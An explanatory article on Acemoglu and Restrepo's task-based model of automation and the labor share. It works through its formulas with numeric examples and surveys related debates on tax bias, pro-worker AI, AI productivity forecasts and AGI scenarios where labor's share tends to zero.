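# Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model of automation and the labor share

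## How the model divides income between workers and machines

The task model of automation is an economic theory of how new technology affects the split of income between workers and the owners of machines, software and other capital. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, developed it in a series of papers in the late 2010s. They wanted to explain the labor share, the fraction of income or value added that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital and firms. In the model, production consists of many tasks that either people or capital can do, and the labor share depends most on which tasks are done by people and which by capital.

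The theory answers an old puzzle. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a satisfactory model of growth had to account for "remarkable historical constancies" (quoted in Smith 2019). One of the regularities he listed in 1961, as *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi 2019) restates it, is that capital's share of GDP shows no trend, which implies that labor's share has none either. Yet over the long period Kaldor had in mind, machines steadily took over work in spinning and weaving, on farms and on the docks. If machines keep taking over work and nothing else changes, labor's share should shrink.

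The labor share was only ever approximately constant. Kraemer (2010) argues that income shares fluctuate strongly over the long run, and that the major theories of growth and distribution are wrong to rely on constant shares, an assumption he calls at best highly questionable. Herrendorf and colleagues find that most of Kaldor's facts still hold for the postwar United States and United Kingdom, but that the US labor share has fallen since 1990. A theory therefore has to allow for a stable labor share without implying that the share is always stable.

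Most of the model comes from two papers. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) sets out the tasks and lets the amount of capital and the direction of research adjust as conditions change. Research can aim at automating old tasks or at creating new ones. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives a simpler version with a compact formula for the labor share, which it uses to interpret US data. It also introduces the term "reinstatement effect" for how new tasks help workers.

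### Tasks and the threshold

Making a shirt requires a design, and then workers or machines must extract fibers, spin, weave, dye and sew. The firm also needs accounting, marketing, transport and sales. The model numbers all such tasks in order. At any moment, the tasks in use run from N−1 to N, so the range always has a length of one.

Machines can do any task on this line up to a threshold, I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. People can also do the tasks below the threshold, but there they have to compete with machines on cost.

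Tasks are ordered along the line so that labor is more productive in higher-numbered tasks. In the 2018 paper, capital is equally productive at every task it can do, so labor has a comparative advantage (it is relatively better) in the higher-numbered, more complex tasks. Suppose an hour of work costs $30 and a machine produces a unit of any task it can do for $10. In a task where a worker finishes two units an hour, labor costs $15 a unit, so the firm uses the machine. In a task where a worker finishes five units an hour, labor costs $6 a unit, so the firm keeps the worker even if a machine could do the task.

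Firms automate a task only if capital can do it and costs less than labor. In the December 2017 version of their 2018 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo separate the tasks that capital can do, which are those up to I, from the tasks that it can do more cheaply than labor. When cost is the limit, a further rise in I changes nothing, because firms leave the new machines unused. When technology is the limit, firms adopt each advance at once. The 2019 paper assumes throughout that technology is the limit, and most of the model's well-known results apply to that case.

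The model allows two kinds of progress. Automation raises I, which moves tasks in the middle of the line from labor to capital. New tasks raise N. They appear at the top of the line, where labor is most productive, and each replaces the lowest task, which capital was doing. This replacement is partly a mathematical convenience, but Acemoglu and Restrepo also defend it as realistic. They point out that the power looms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries are no use in a modern textile mill, and that old bookkeeping methods do not fit a computerized office.

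Economists more often model technology without tasks. They write output as Y = F(A_K K, A_L L), where K and L are the quantities of capital and labor and the two A terms measure how productive each is. Progress raises one of the A terms, which makes capital or labor better at everything it does. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this describes industrial robots poorly. A welding robot allows capital to do a job that only people did before, without improving the factory's existing machines or making its welders more productive. In *Modeling Automation* (2018), a short companion paper, they stress that automating tasks always lowers the labor share and can lower the wage for realistic parameter values, whereas the usual kind of progress can raise or lower the share.

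### The labor share formula

The 2019 paper keeps the two A terms and adds the assignment of tasks. Its formula for the labor share is:

labor share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × ((R / A_K) / (W / A_L))^(1 − σ)]

Everything after "1 +" is the ratio of capital's income to labor's. If capital earns two thirds as much as labor, for instance, the labor share is 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 60%.

Γ (gamma) is the task content of production, the share of tasks that labor does, adjusted for how productive labor and capital are at their respective tasks. It rises when N rises and falls when I rises. W is the wage, and R is the rental rate of capital, the price of using a machine for a given time. Dividing each by its A term gives an effective price, the cost of a unit of useful work rather than a unit of time. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily production shifts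 toward a task when it becomes cheaper.

When σ is below 1, tasks complement each other. Firms cannot easily do without the expensive ones, so a rise in labor's effective price increases labor's share. When σ is above 1, the same rise reduces it. The usual production function contains only this price channel, which is weak because the estimates of σ that Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on are a little below 1. Their baseline is 0.8. Suppose the labor share starts at 60%, with equal effective prices for labor and capital. At the baseline σ, even halving labor's effective price relative to capital's lowers the share only to about 57%. Reducing Γ from 0.6 to 0.5 from the same starting point lowers it to 50%.

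In the simplest case, when σ equals 1, the price term drops out of the formula and the productivity adjustment drops out of Γ. The labor share is then N − I, the length of the range of tasks that people do.

If N = 1 and I = 0.4, the tasks run from 0 to 1, machines do the first 40% of them, and workers earn 60% of income. When automation raises I to 0.5, the labor share falls to 50%. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, the tasks run from 0.1 to 1.1, workers do those between 0.5 and 1.1, and the labor share returns to 60%. Machines still do the tasks between 0.4 and 0.5, but workers have gained an equal range of new tasks between 1 and 1.1.

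The amount of new work required depends on whether new tasks replace old ones. The 2019 paper's appendix also includes a version in which new tasks are added without retiring any old ones, so the line of tasks runs from 0 to N. Labor's share in the simplest case is then (N − I)/N, and after the same automation step N would have to reach 1.25, rather than 1.1, to bring that share back to 60%. Every effect on the labor share still has the same direction.

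### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

A smaller labor share reduces workers' total income only if output does not grow enough to make up for it. The total wage bill equals output times the labor share. Suppose output starts at 100 and workers receive 60. Automating a tenth of all tasks lowers their share to half, so output must rise by 20%, to 120, for the wage bill to stay at 60.

When capital takes over tasks, the same workers have to crowd into the tasks that remain, which pushes the wage down. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The productivity effect pushes the wage up, because cheaper production raises output and with it the demand for all the work that people still do. Automation always has both effects, and theory alone does not determine which is larger.

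Firms gain because capital does the newly automated tasks for less than labor did, and this productivity effect is proportional to the difference in cost. The appendix to the 2019 paper gives an exact expression, which for σ = 1 is simple enough to work out for the example. In the table, the quantities of capital and labor are fixed, and the cost comparison is averaged over the whole step from I = 0.4 to I = 0.5.

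| Capital's cost in the newly automated tasks | Output | Labor share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| By the last task, no cheaper than labor | 102 | 50% | 51 |
| Half of labor's cost | 107 | 50% | 54 |
| About a sixth of labor's cost | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| A tenth of labor's cost | 126 | 50% | 63 |

Workers' total wage bill shrinks unless machines can do the work for about a sixth of what labor costs or less, although the economy as a whole is richer in every row of the table. These numbers are specific to this example, in which machines take over a tenth of all tasks at once and no additional machines have been built yet, but the pattern is general.

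In this model, mediocre machines harm workers more than the brilliant ones people tend to fear. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these mediocre machines "so-so technologies", meaning that they are good enough for a firm to adopt but barely better than the workers they replace. They displace as much labor as brilliant machines would, with almost no productivity gain to offset the loss. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives and which most people consider low-quality. In 2019 they suspected that several uses of artificial intelligence might also be so-so technologies, in tasks that were hard for machines at the time.

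Since the saving from automation depends on the cost of labor, the same machine can help workers in one country and hurt them in another. Automation saves a lot where wages are high and workers are scarce, which tends to raise the demand for labor, but it saves little where wages are low. Acemoglu and Restrepo write that this "might explain" why automation appears to have had more positive effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are aging quickly, than in the United States. These countries also differ from the United States in many other ways.

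New tasks have two effects, and both raise labor demand. They shift work toward people, which is called the reinstatement effect, and they raise productivity because they use labor where it has a comparative advantage. In the example, if the machines work at half of labor's cost, output is 107 and the wage bill is 54. Raising N to 1.1 restores labor's 60% share and increases the wage bill to 64, before counting any extra output from the new tasks.

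In an economy with many sectors, automation can also affect the labor share by shifting spending between sectors, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the composition effect. If automation in one sector shifts spending toward sectors that pay a larger part of their income to workers, the aggregate labor share may not fall even though the automating sector's does. Their example is American farming in the nineteenth century. As farms mechanized, activity moved to industry, which was much more labor-intensive.

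In a later survey of this literature, Restrepo also describes the model as having a positive productivity effect and a negative displacement effect. He finds wide qualitative support for the displacement effects of automation.

### What changes when capital can grow

The analysis so far assumes a fixed stock of machines, which is reasonable over a year or two but not over a generation. Automation makes capital more useful, which raises its return and leads people to save and invest more. The 2018 paper includes this response, and doing so changes the predicted effect of automation on wages.

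On a balanced growth path, output grows steadily and both the labor share and the return to capital stay constant. The model has two main requirements for the economy to follow such a path in the long run with people and machines both still working. Labor's productivity must rise exponentially along the line of tasks, so that each batch of new tasks brings the same percentage gain as the last, and I and N must advance at the same rate.

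The simplest case, where the labor share is N − I, illustrates the second requirement. If N and I both rise by 0.02 a year, the range of tasks that people do stays the same length. The tasks in it keep changing, and since people are more productive in the newer ones, output and wages grow. If I rises by 0.02 a year and N by only 0.01, labor's share of income falls by one percentage point a year. On this account, the labor share stays constant, as Kaldor described, because two processes happen to run at the same speed, and nothing in the task set-up itself forces them to. The 2018 paper proposes a mechanism, based on researchers' incentives, that could keep their speeds equal. It also describes a path on which capital ends up doing every task and the labor share is zero.

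Suppose automation gains a permanent lead, so that N − I falls to a lower level and stays there while both thresholds go back to rising at the same pace. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that, as long as technology is what limits automation, the labor share is permanently lower. Employment is also lower in their model, because people choose to work less when total income rises by more than the wage. But the wage ends up higher than it would have been without the extra automation.

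In the long run, the return to capital depends on how patient savers are, how fast machines wear out and how fast the economy grows. A one-time lead for automation changes none of these, so it can raise the return only temporarily. The higher return draws in investment, which makes machines more plentiful and brings the return back to its normal level. Labor is then the only factor whose price can rise, so the productivity gain goes to wages. In the model, a productivity gain equals the change in the wage, weighted by labor's share of income, plus the change in the return to capital, weighted by capital's share. If the return is unchanged and labor's share is 50%, a 1% productivity gain raises the wage by about 2%.

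When machines work at half of labor's cost, the short-run and long-run effects of automation on wages can differ widely. Right after the automation step, output is 107, the wage bill has dropped from 60 to 54, and the return to capital has risen by about a third. The higher return attracts investment. If employment stays the same, the return is back to normal once the capital stock has grown by about 80%. By then output has reached 144, and workers, whose share is still 50%, receive 72. The wage, which fell by a tenth at first, ends up a fifth higher than at the start. Capital owners' income grows by 80% over the same period, from 40 to 72.

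The labor share can therefore fall without wages falling. Automation lowers the share whenever firms use the new machines, and more investment does not fully reverse this. If σ is below 1, the extra capital restores part of the lost share. If σ equals 1, it restores none, and if σ is above 1, it lowers the share further, even as the wage rises.

The long-run gain in wages also has limits. So-so technologies barely raise productivity, so investment has little gain to pass on to workers. The 2018 paper finds that with these technologies, wages fall at first and then return to about where they would have been without automation. The speed of the recovery depends on how quickly people are willing to put off consumption and build up capital, and it may come too late for someone in the middle of a career. The basic model also has only one kind of worker, so the average wage can rise even if workers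 whose tasks were automated suffer heavy losses.

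## The case that new tasks can keep the labor share stable

The labor share stays constant only if new tasks keep pace with automation, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 paper gives a reason why they might. When automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks, wages are low relative to what workers can produce in the tasks that would be automated next, so further automation is less profitable than before. Inventors, who respond to profit, then shift toward creating new tasks until labor regains its share.

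### How research could restore the balance

The model has a fixed number of scientists, who work either on automating tasks or on creating new ones. Each scientist working on automation raises I at the rate κ_I (kappa), and each one working on new tasks raises N at the rate κ_N. V_I and V_N are the values of the resulting inventions, meaning the profits an inventor can expect from them over time, discounted to the present. Scientists go where their work is worth more, so both kinds of research continue side by side only if:

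κ_I × V_I = κ_N × V_N

Scientists can be split unevenly between automation and new tasks even when the returns to both are equal. If scientists can each automate tasks twice as fast as they can create new ones, two thirds of all scientists must work on new tasks for I and N to advance at the same rate.

The value of an automation technology depends on how much it saves. Suppose again that the wage is $30 an hour and that a machine costs $10 a unit in any task it can do. In the next task due for automation, a worker finishes two units an hour, so labor costs $15 a unit and a machine would save $5. In the newest task, a worker finishes 7.5 units an hour, so labor costs $4 a unit, which is $6 less than the machine costs in the old task that the new one replaces.

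Now a run of lucky discoveries automates a tenth of all tasks. The table shows rounded figures for the simplest case of the model, where σ equals 1. The middle column describes the economy after investment has brought the return to capital back to normal.

| | Before the burst | After the burst | After new tasks catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Hourly wage | $30 | $32 | $37.50 |
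| Labor's cost in the next task to automate | $15 | $12.80 | $15 |
| Saving from automating that task | $5 | $2.80 | $5 |
| Saving from a new task | $6 | $5.73 | $6 |

The burst raises the wage by about 7%, but workers are 25% more productive in the task now next in line for automation, so labor is cheaper there. The saving from further automation therefore drops by almost half, while the saving from a new task drops by less than 5%. If profits are proportional to these savings and both kinds of research paid equally well before, research on new tasks now pays about 70% more than research on automation. Scientists switch to it, N grows faster than I, and wages rise until labor again costs $15 in the next task to automate. At that point the two returns are equal and the labor share is back at 60%.

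The result requires people to discount the future heavily enough, because very patient savers would make capital so cheap that machines would end up doing every task. It also requires moderate growth, because if firms expect wages to rise very fast, a new task that relies on people looks like a poor investment even while labor is cheap.

The productivity of automation research, κ_I, must also be high enough relative to that of research on new tasks, κ_N. A burst of automation lowers the returns to both kinds of research, and the economy corrects itself only if the return to automation falls further. A high κ_I gives more weight to that fall. When κ_I is too low relative to κ_N, the economy may have several balanced paths, or a single one on which people do all the work. The burst must also be temporary, because a lasting change that makes automation easier leaves labor with a smaller share.

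The 2018 paper also makes the convenient assumption that inventors must compensate the owner of the technology they replace, and so earn only the value of the improvement. Real innovators often destroy their predecessors' profits without paying for them. In a 2018 brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that allowing for this gives similar results, but that a unique and stable path then requires stricter conditions. An inventor who pays no compensation takes over all the profit from a task, so the cost of the labor previously used in it matters less when deciding what to invent. This weakens the incentive that should redirect research.

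History is at least consistent with the argument. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) note in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that the US labor share rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite heavy automation. They also report that in 2020 labor received 60.5% of GDP in Northern America and 43.4% in Northern Africa, although Northern America uses far more machines. So more machines need not mean a smaller labor share. But neither fact shows that cheap labor drew inventors toward new tasks, and the 2018 brief lists the response of research to wages and policy among the questions most in need of evidence.

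The correction can also be slow. British weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages did not recover broadly until new work in railways, manufacturing and offices raised them.

### Why markets may automate too much

Even if the economy corrects itself, it may end up with more automation than is best for society. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage, but the cost to society of using a worker is the value of what that person would otherwise do with the time, which is often less than the wage. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, the best alternative use of that hour is worth $15, and a machine can do the same work for $18. The firm saves $2 by automating, but society spends $18 to free up labor worth $15.

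Firms may even seek out such cases. Workers whose knowledge is central to a profitable product often earn more than they could elsewhere, which gives managers a reason to make them replaceable. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at these better-paid tasks. Owners can gain from this even if total output falls.

Taxes add to the bias. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the US tax system increasingly favors capital over labor. By their estimates, as Brown reported for MIT Sloan, the average tax rate on labor has been about 25% over the last few decades, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell to 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a summary of the same research, puts the labor rate above 28.5%. If a job costs $100 with labor and $105 with a machine, taxes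 of 25% and 5% raise these costs to $125 and about $110, so the firm buys the machine even though it costs more before tax.

Removing the bias would raise the labor share only a little. The three economists calculate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. According to the 2026 paper, labor's share of US national income fell from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016. The reform would recover roughly an eighth of that loss.

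Critics dispute both the estimates and the remedy. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, rejects the comparison of tax rates in *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) and warns that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument leaves out the useful work people can do once a self-checkout machine frees them from the till. The task model gives these critics some support, because in the model investment turns productivity gains into higher wages in the long run, though their case is weakest for so-so technologies.

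Acemoglu and his co-authors also blame the technology industry. Leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation software, and start-ups that hope to sell to them or on their platforms have reason to develop similar products. Many researchers also treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), used in the 2026 paper to mean machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal. This explanation has less evidence behind it than the one about taxes. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI development goes toward automation, and they rely on anecdotal evidence.

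### AI that gives people new work

If the market leans toward automation, governments could try to steer research away from it, as Acemoglu and two other MIT economists, David Autor and Simon Johnson, argue in the 2026 paper. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they find that only technologies that create new tasks clearly qualify.

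Their main examples come from electrical work. An electric cable stripper makes electricians faster at something they already do and leaves the labor share roughly unchanged, while a robot that installs the cable lowers it. Ethernet, fiber optics and lighting that responds to people in the room raised the labor share because they required wiring that no electrician had installed before. A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin, could raise or lower the labor share. It lets a technician do what used to take a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse, which helps the technician but may devalue the skills of the others.

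The same distinctions apply to AI. For aircraft maintenance, the paper describes a hypothetical tool that guides untrained people through each repair, which would destroy the value of a mechanic's training. An assistant for trained mechanics would help them with rare faults, but might also let novices compete with veterans. A program that taught mechanics to service spacecraft would prepare them for work that few people do yet, and it is the only one of these tools that the paper calls unequivocally pro-worker.

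Acemoglu and colleagues think AI suits this role because a system that advises an expert can be useful even if it sometimes errs, while one that acts alone has to be right nearly every time. They consider AGI distant, though they do not rule it out. Their argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable on its own, and it concerns what is feasible rather than what firms will find most profitable.

There is little evidence from tools already in use. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has an AI assistant that reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on how it affected wages. The evidence is better for a delivery platform in China, which added a tool that converts speech to text and back so that couriers with hearing impairments could call customers. Their customer reviews then caught up with those of other couriers. The tool helped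 these workers, but other couriers were already making such calls, so by the paper's definitions it looks closer to the oximeter than to a tool that creates new tasks.

The paper proposes nine policies, including more equal taxes on labor and capital, stricter antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI. According to the paper, governments have the most leverage in health care and education, where they pay much of the bill. One precedent is a 2009 law that used incentives and penalties to promote electronic health records, which spread from about 10% of US hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. But in that case the government knew what it wanted hospitals to buy.

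The economist Joshua Gans objects to proposed policies for pro-worker AI because he thinks nobody can reliably judge in advance what a technology will do to workers. In *WTF is pro-Worker AI?*, he points out that education also makes scarce skills more common, yet few people would hesitate to call it good for workers. He thinks a case for intervention should begin with something the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution, and he sees no obvious connection between these policies and such a failure.

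The 2026 paper gives an example of the forecasting problem. It compares an AI assistant that guides cleaners and checks their work with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The authors guess that the two tools use similar technology, and they cannot say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for tighter control too.

Gans argues persuasively that picking technologies is difficult, but is less persuasive about market failure. Wages above the social cost of labor are a recognizable distortion, and if the estimates are right, so is a tax system that favors machines. Governments could correct the tax bias without predicting which inventions will create new tasks, as they would have to do to subsidize particular "pro-worker" tools.

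### Acemoglu's forecast for AI

New tasks are more likely to keep up with automation if automation is slow, and Acemoglu expects AI to change the economy slowly. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) estimates AI's effect on productivity over ten years. It uses Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. Acemoglu therefore had to estimate only the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving in those tasks.

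According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, Acemoglu estimated that AI could profitably perform only about 5% of tasks within the decade. With an average cost saving of about 14%, this would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by roughly 0.66%. GDP would rise more, by around 1%, because higher productivity also attracts investment. Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% rise in global GDP over ten years. A critical reply, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, puts his productivity estimate at about 0.06% a year and contrasts it with the immense effects that many other economists expect.

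Acemoglu predicted that AI would widen the gap between capital and labor income. He also warned that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, could harm society. Such tasks could support labor's share while making people worse off.

Acemoglu has kept to his view since then. He used the same method in the paper, which appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review titled its February 2026 podcast interview with him *AI Is Not Improving Productivity*. In April he said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

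The 5% figure is the part of the forecast most likely to be out of date, because it comes from studies of much weaker AI systems than those available in late 2026. With four times as many tasks and the same average saving, productivity would rise by about 2.6% over the decade, or roughly a quarter of a percent a year. The method also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out gains from new products or faster scientific research.

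US labor productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That number does not directly test Acemoglu's forecast, which covers only AI's contribution over a decade. It measures output per hour, which also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, and it combines the effects of AI with everything else that changed that year. An AI contribution of 0.06% a year would be too small to detect in the total. A better test would measure how many tasks firms do more cheaply with AI and how much they save on each.

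## The case that AI ends the balance

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, labor's share of income recovers after a temporary burst of automation, but it may not recover after a permanent change. Labor permanently loses part of its share if automation research becomes easier, and it can lose its entire share if capital becomes productive enough.

### Permanent losses in the 2018 model

In the earlier example, a burst of automation cut labor's share to 50%, and scientists switched to creating new tasks because that research then paid about 70% more than automation research. Suppose instead that the share fell because every scientist working on automation had permanently become 70% more productive. Their extra discoveries make up for the smaller saving from each discovery, so both kinds of research pay equally well at a labor share of 50%. Scientists have no reason to switch, and the share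 stays at 50%.

In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) left open whether automating tasks had become easier relative to creating new ones. If it had, they wrote, the new technologies were only the first stage of a shift toward worse long-run prospects for labor. AI that sped up both kinds of research equally would leave the balance roughly where it was, because only their relative ease matters.

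The labor share can also fall all the way to zero. The 2018 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo allows a path on which machines do every task if

ρ < B − δ − θg

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate, or how impatient savers are. B is what a unit of capital would produce in a year if machines did everything, δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and g is the economy's growth rate on a balanced growth path. θ (theta) measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, and therefore how much extra return they want for saving when they expect to be richer later.

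If δ = 5%, θ = 1, g = 2% and the discount rate is 3%, capital must earn 10% a year to satisfy savers: 3% for their impatience, 5% for depreciation and 2% for growth. If B is 9%, an economy run entirely by machines earns too little to sustain that investment, and labor keeps a role. If B is 12%, it earns more than enough, so full automation becomes possible, with output growing by 4% a year without any workers. For that to happen, automation technology must also catch up with every new task.

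### Horses and new tasks

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee retell the comparison in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced the stagecoach. Then the internal combustion engine arrived and the trend reversed, which horses' owners could not have predicted from sixty years of rising demand.

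Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex activities. Railroads and cranes displaced coachmen and dock workers but also needed engineers, machinists, repairers and conductors.

This answer assumes that people are cheaper than machines for new tasks, at least at first. In the simplest version of the model, the labor share rose from 50% back to 60% when new tasks equal to a tenth of the total appeared, because people did all of them. If AI did half of those new tasks from the day they appeared, the share would recover only to 55%. If AI did all of them, the share would stay at 50%, however many new tasks inventors created.

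Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to expect AI to end the balance. They break work down into very small "atomistic" tasks, close to basic functions of the brain, and argue that a new job only recombines them. The seemingly new task of writing prompts for AI systems, for example, consists of things people already did: deciding what they want, drafting, reading the result, judging it and trying again. On this view, a machine that has mastered the components needs little extra to do the new job.

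Some evidence for this comes from inside OpenAI, which announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a system that carries out well-defined research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

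AI labs are a favorable setting for AI agents, since the staff know the tools and much of the work is code. A day's work by an agent may also be worth far less than a researcher's, and an agent that can do a task isn't necessarily cheaper than a person. Still, the ability of machines to do days of research casts some doubt on the claim that new and complex work goes to people by default.

### Restrepo's economy with AGI

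Restrepo, now at Yale, has since worked out what happens if that claim fails completely. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with compute, meaning computing resources. It need not be practical to automate everything, only possible at some finite cost. People and compute can both do any kind of work:

work done = human labor + compute used / α

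The symbol α (alpha) stands for the compute needed to match one unit of human work. This amount may be small for bookkeeping and enormous for therapy. For physical work, Restrepo counts the machines' energy use as well as the compute. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, or its price soars. Likely examples are producing food and energy, running logistics and doing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps judging court cases, can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive.

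In the long run, compute does all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, although the textbook account of trade suggests that people and machines should each specialize. If machines baked all the bread and people made all the wine, bread output would grow with compute while wine output stayed fixed. An economy that needs more of both would use some of its machines to make wine. People might still make wine, but they would no longer be the only source of it.

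Their wages then depend on the cost of replacing them. Suppose the compute needed to match an hour of someone's work could produce $40 of output elsewhere. If the wage were $50, firms would use compute instead, and if it were $30, they would hire people and free up the compute. The wage therefore settles at $40. People in supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise firms would automate that work too.

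Once compute does every bottleneck task, labor keeps its value but is no longer scarce in the way that made wages grow with output. Total output is then proportional to compute plus human work, where human work is measured by the compute needed to replace it. (Any supplementary work left to people adds somewhat less than that.) If all human work equals 1 unit of compute and the economy has 9 units of actual compute, labor's share is 10%. With 99 units, output is ten times higher but workers earn the same total, so their share is 1%. As compute keeps growing, the labor share tends to zero without any fall in wages.

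Judging by estimates of computing capacity, this outcome is still years away. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and at least 10¹⁵ for one human brain. At those rates, eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. If compute doubled every year, it would match the lowest estimate of human capacity in 13 years and the highest in about 23.

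Wages can rise in an extension of the model where AI also does science. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, which raises the value of human work that replaces compute. But output grows faster than wages because the amount of compute is also growing, so labor's share still tends to zero.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than before AGI. If they did, some of them could move to a zone without AI and earn their old wages by producing as they did before. The argument requires that labor and compute be the only scarce resources, since people in the zone would otherwise have to compete with the AI economy for land and materials. It also applies only to workers as a group, so particular workers can still lose a great deal. Wages adjust gradually when the supply of compute sets the pace of automation. If the pace depends on new algorithms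 instead, firms adopt each one immediately, and workers' pay drops suddenly when an algorithm takes over their last remaining task.

### Whether human tasks run out

Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier conclusion about wages. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine would need, and assume that machines can do steadily more complex tasks. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines eventually pass it and no task remains that only people can do. If there is no maximum, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever.

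The paper simulates four scenarios, all starting from a labor share of 66%.

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly with output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
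| Bout of automation | Shrink fast at first, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a baseline AGI scenario in which output eventually grows by 18% a year while the labor share "declines dramatically". In this scenario, wages collapse before every task is automated because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that remain. Once those tasks can't occupy everyone, some people must do automated tasks alongside machines, and they earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

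The wage collapse and Restrepo's result can both hold because the two papers measure from different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do about 60% of tasks. With the values used in their simulations, the wage falls by about 64%, to exactly what workers would have earned with no automation. Workers may therefore earn no less than they would have without automation, but far less than they do today.

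Even an endless supply of human tasks doesn't guarantee a stable labor share. For the same parameter values and a constant savings rate, the share settles at a positive level if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year. If the fraction shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages stagnate and the share goes to zero. Between those rates, wages grow forever but more slowly than output. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%. The growth rates in the March 2024 version of the paper imply that labor's share also tends to zero in this middle range, although the text states that it tends to one.

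Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh, who give priests and judges as examples, call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

### Replies to Restrepo

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, also begin with whether people would pay for human work for its own sake. They doubt that compute could replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators value. Restrepo, in the slides for *We Wont Be Missed*, answers that such work competes with AI-made entertainment and is unlikely to be a bottleneck, and that even an art form everyone valued without limit would support growing wages for only a few people. This seems right for stadium sports, where a handful of stars can serve millions of viewers, but it is less convincing for nursing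 or teaching, where one person can look after only a limited number of people.

Thompson and colleagues make a stronger argument about wages. They point out that a comparison with a world before any automation doesn't show whether workers would gain from moving beyond today's partly automated economy. Korinek and Suh's simulations show how much workers could lose. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value of what they produce.

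They also question whether compute will keep growing. According to data they cite, microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown so far, but they too have theoretical limits. If compute stopped growing at 9 units in the example above, labor would keep its 10%. They also cite an estimate that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades in tasks computer vision could already perform, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

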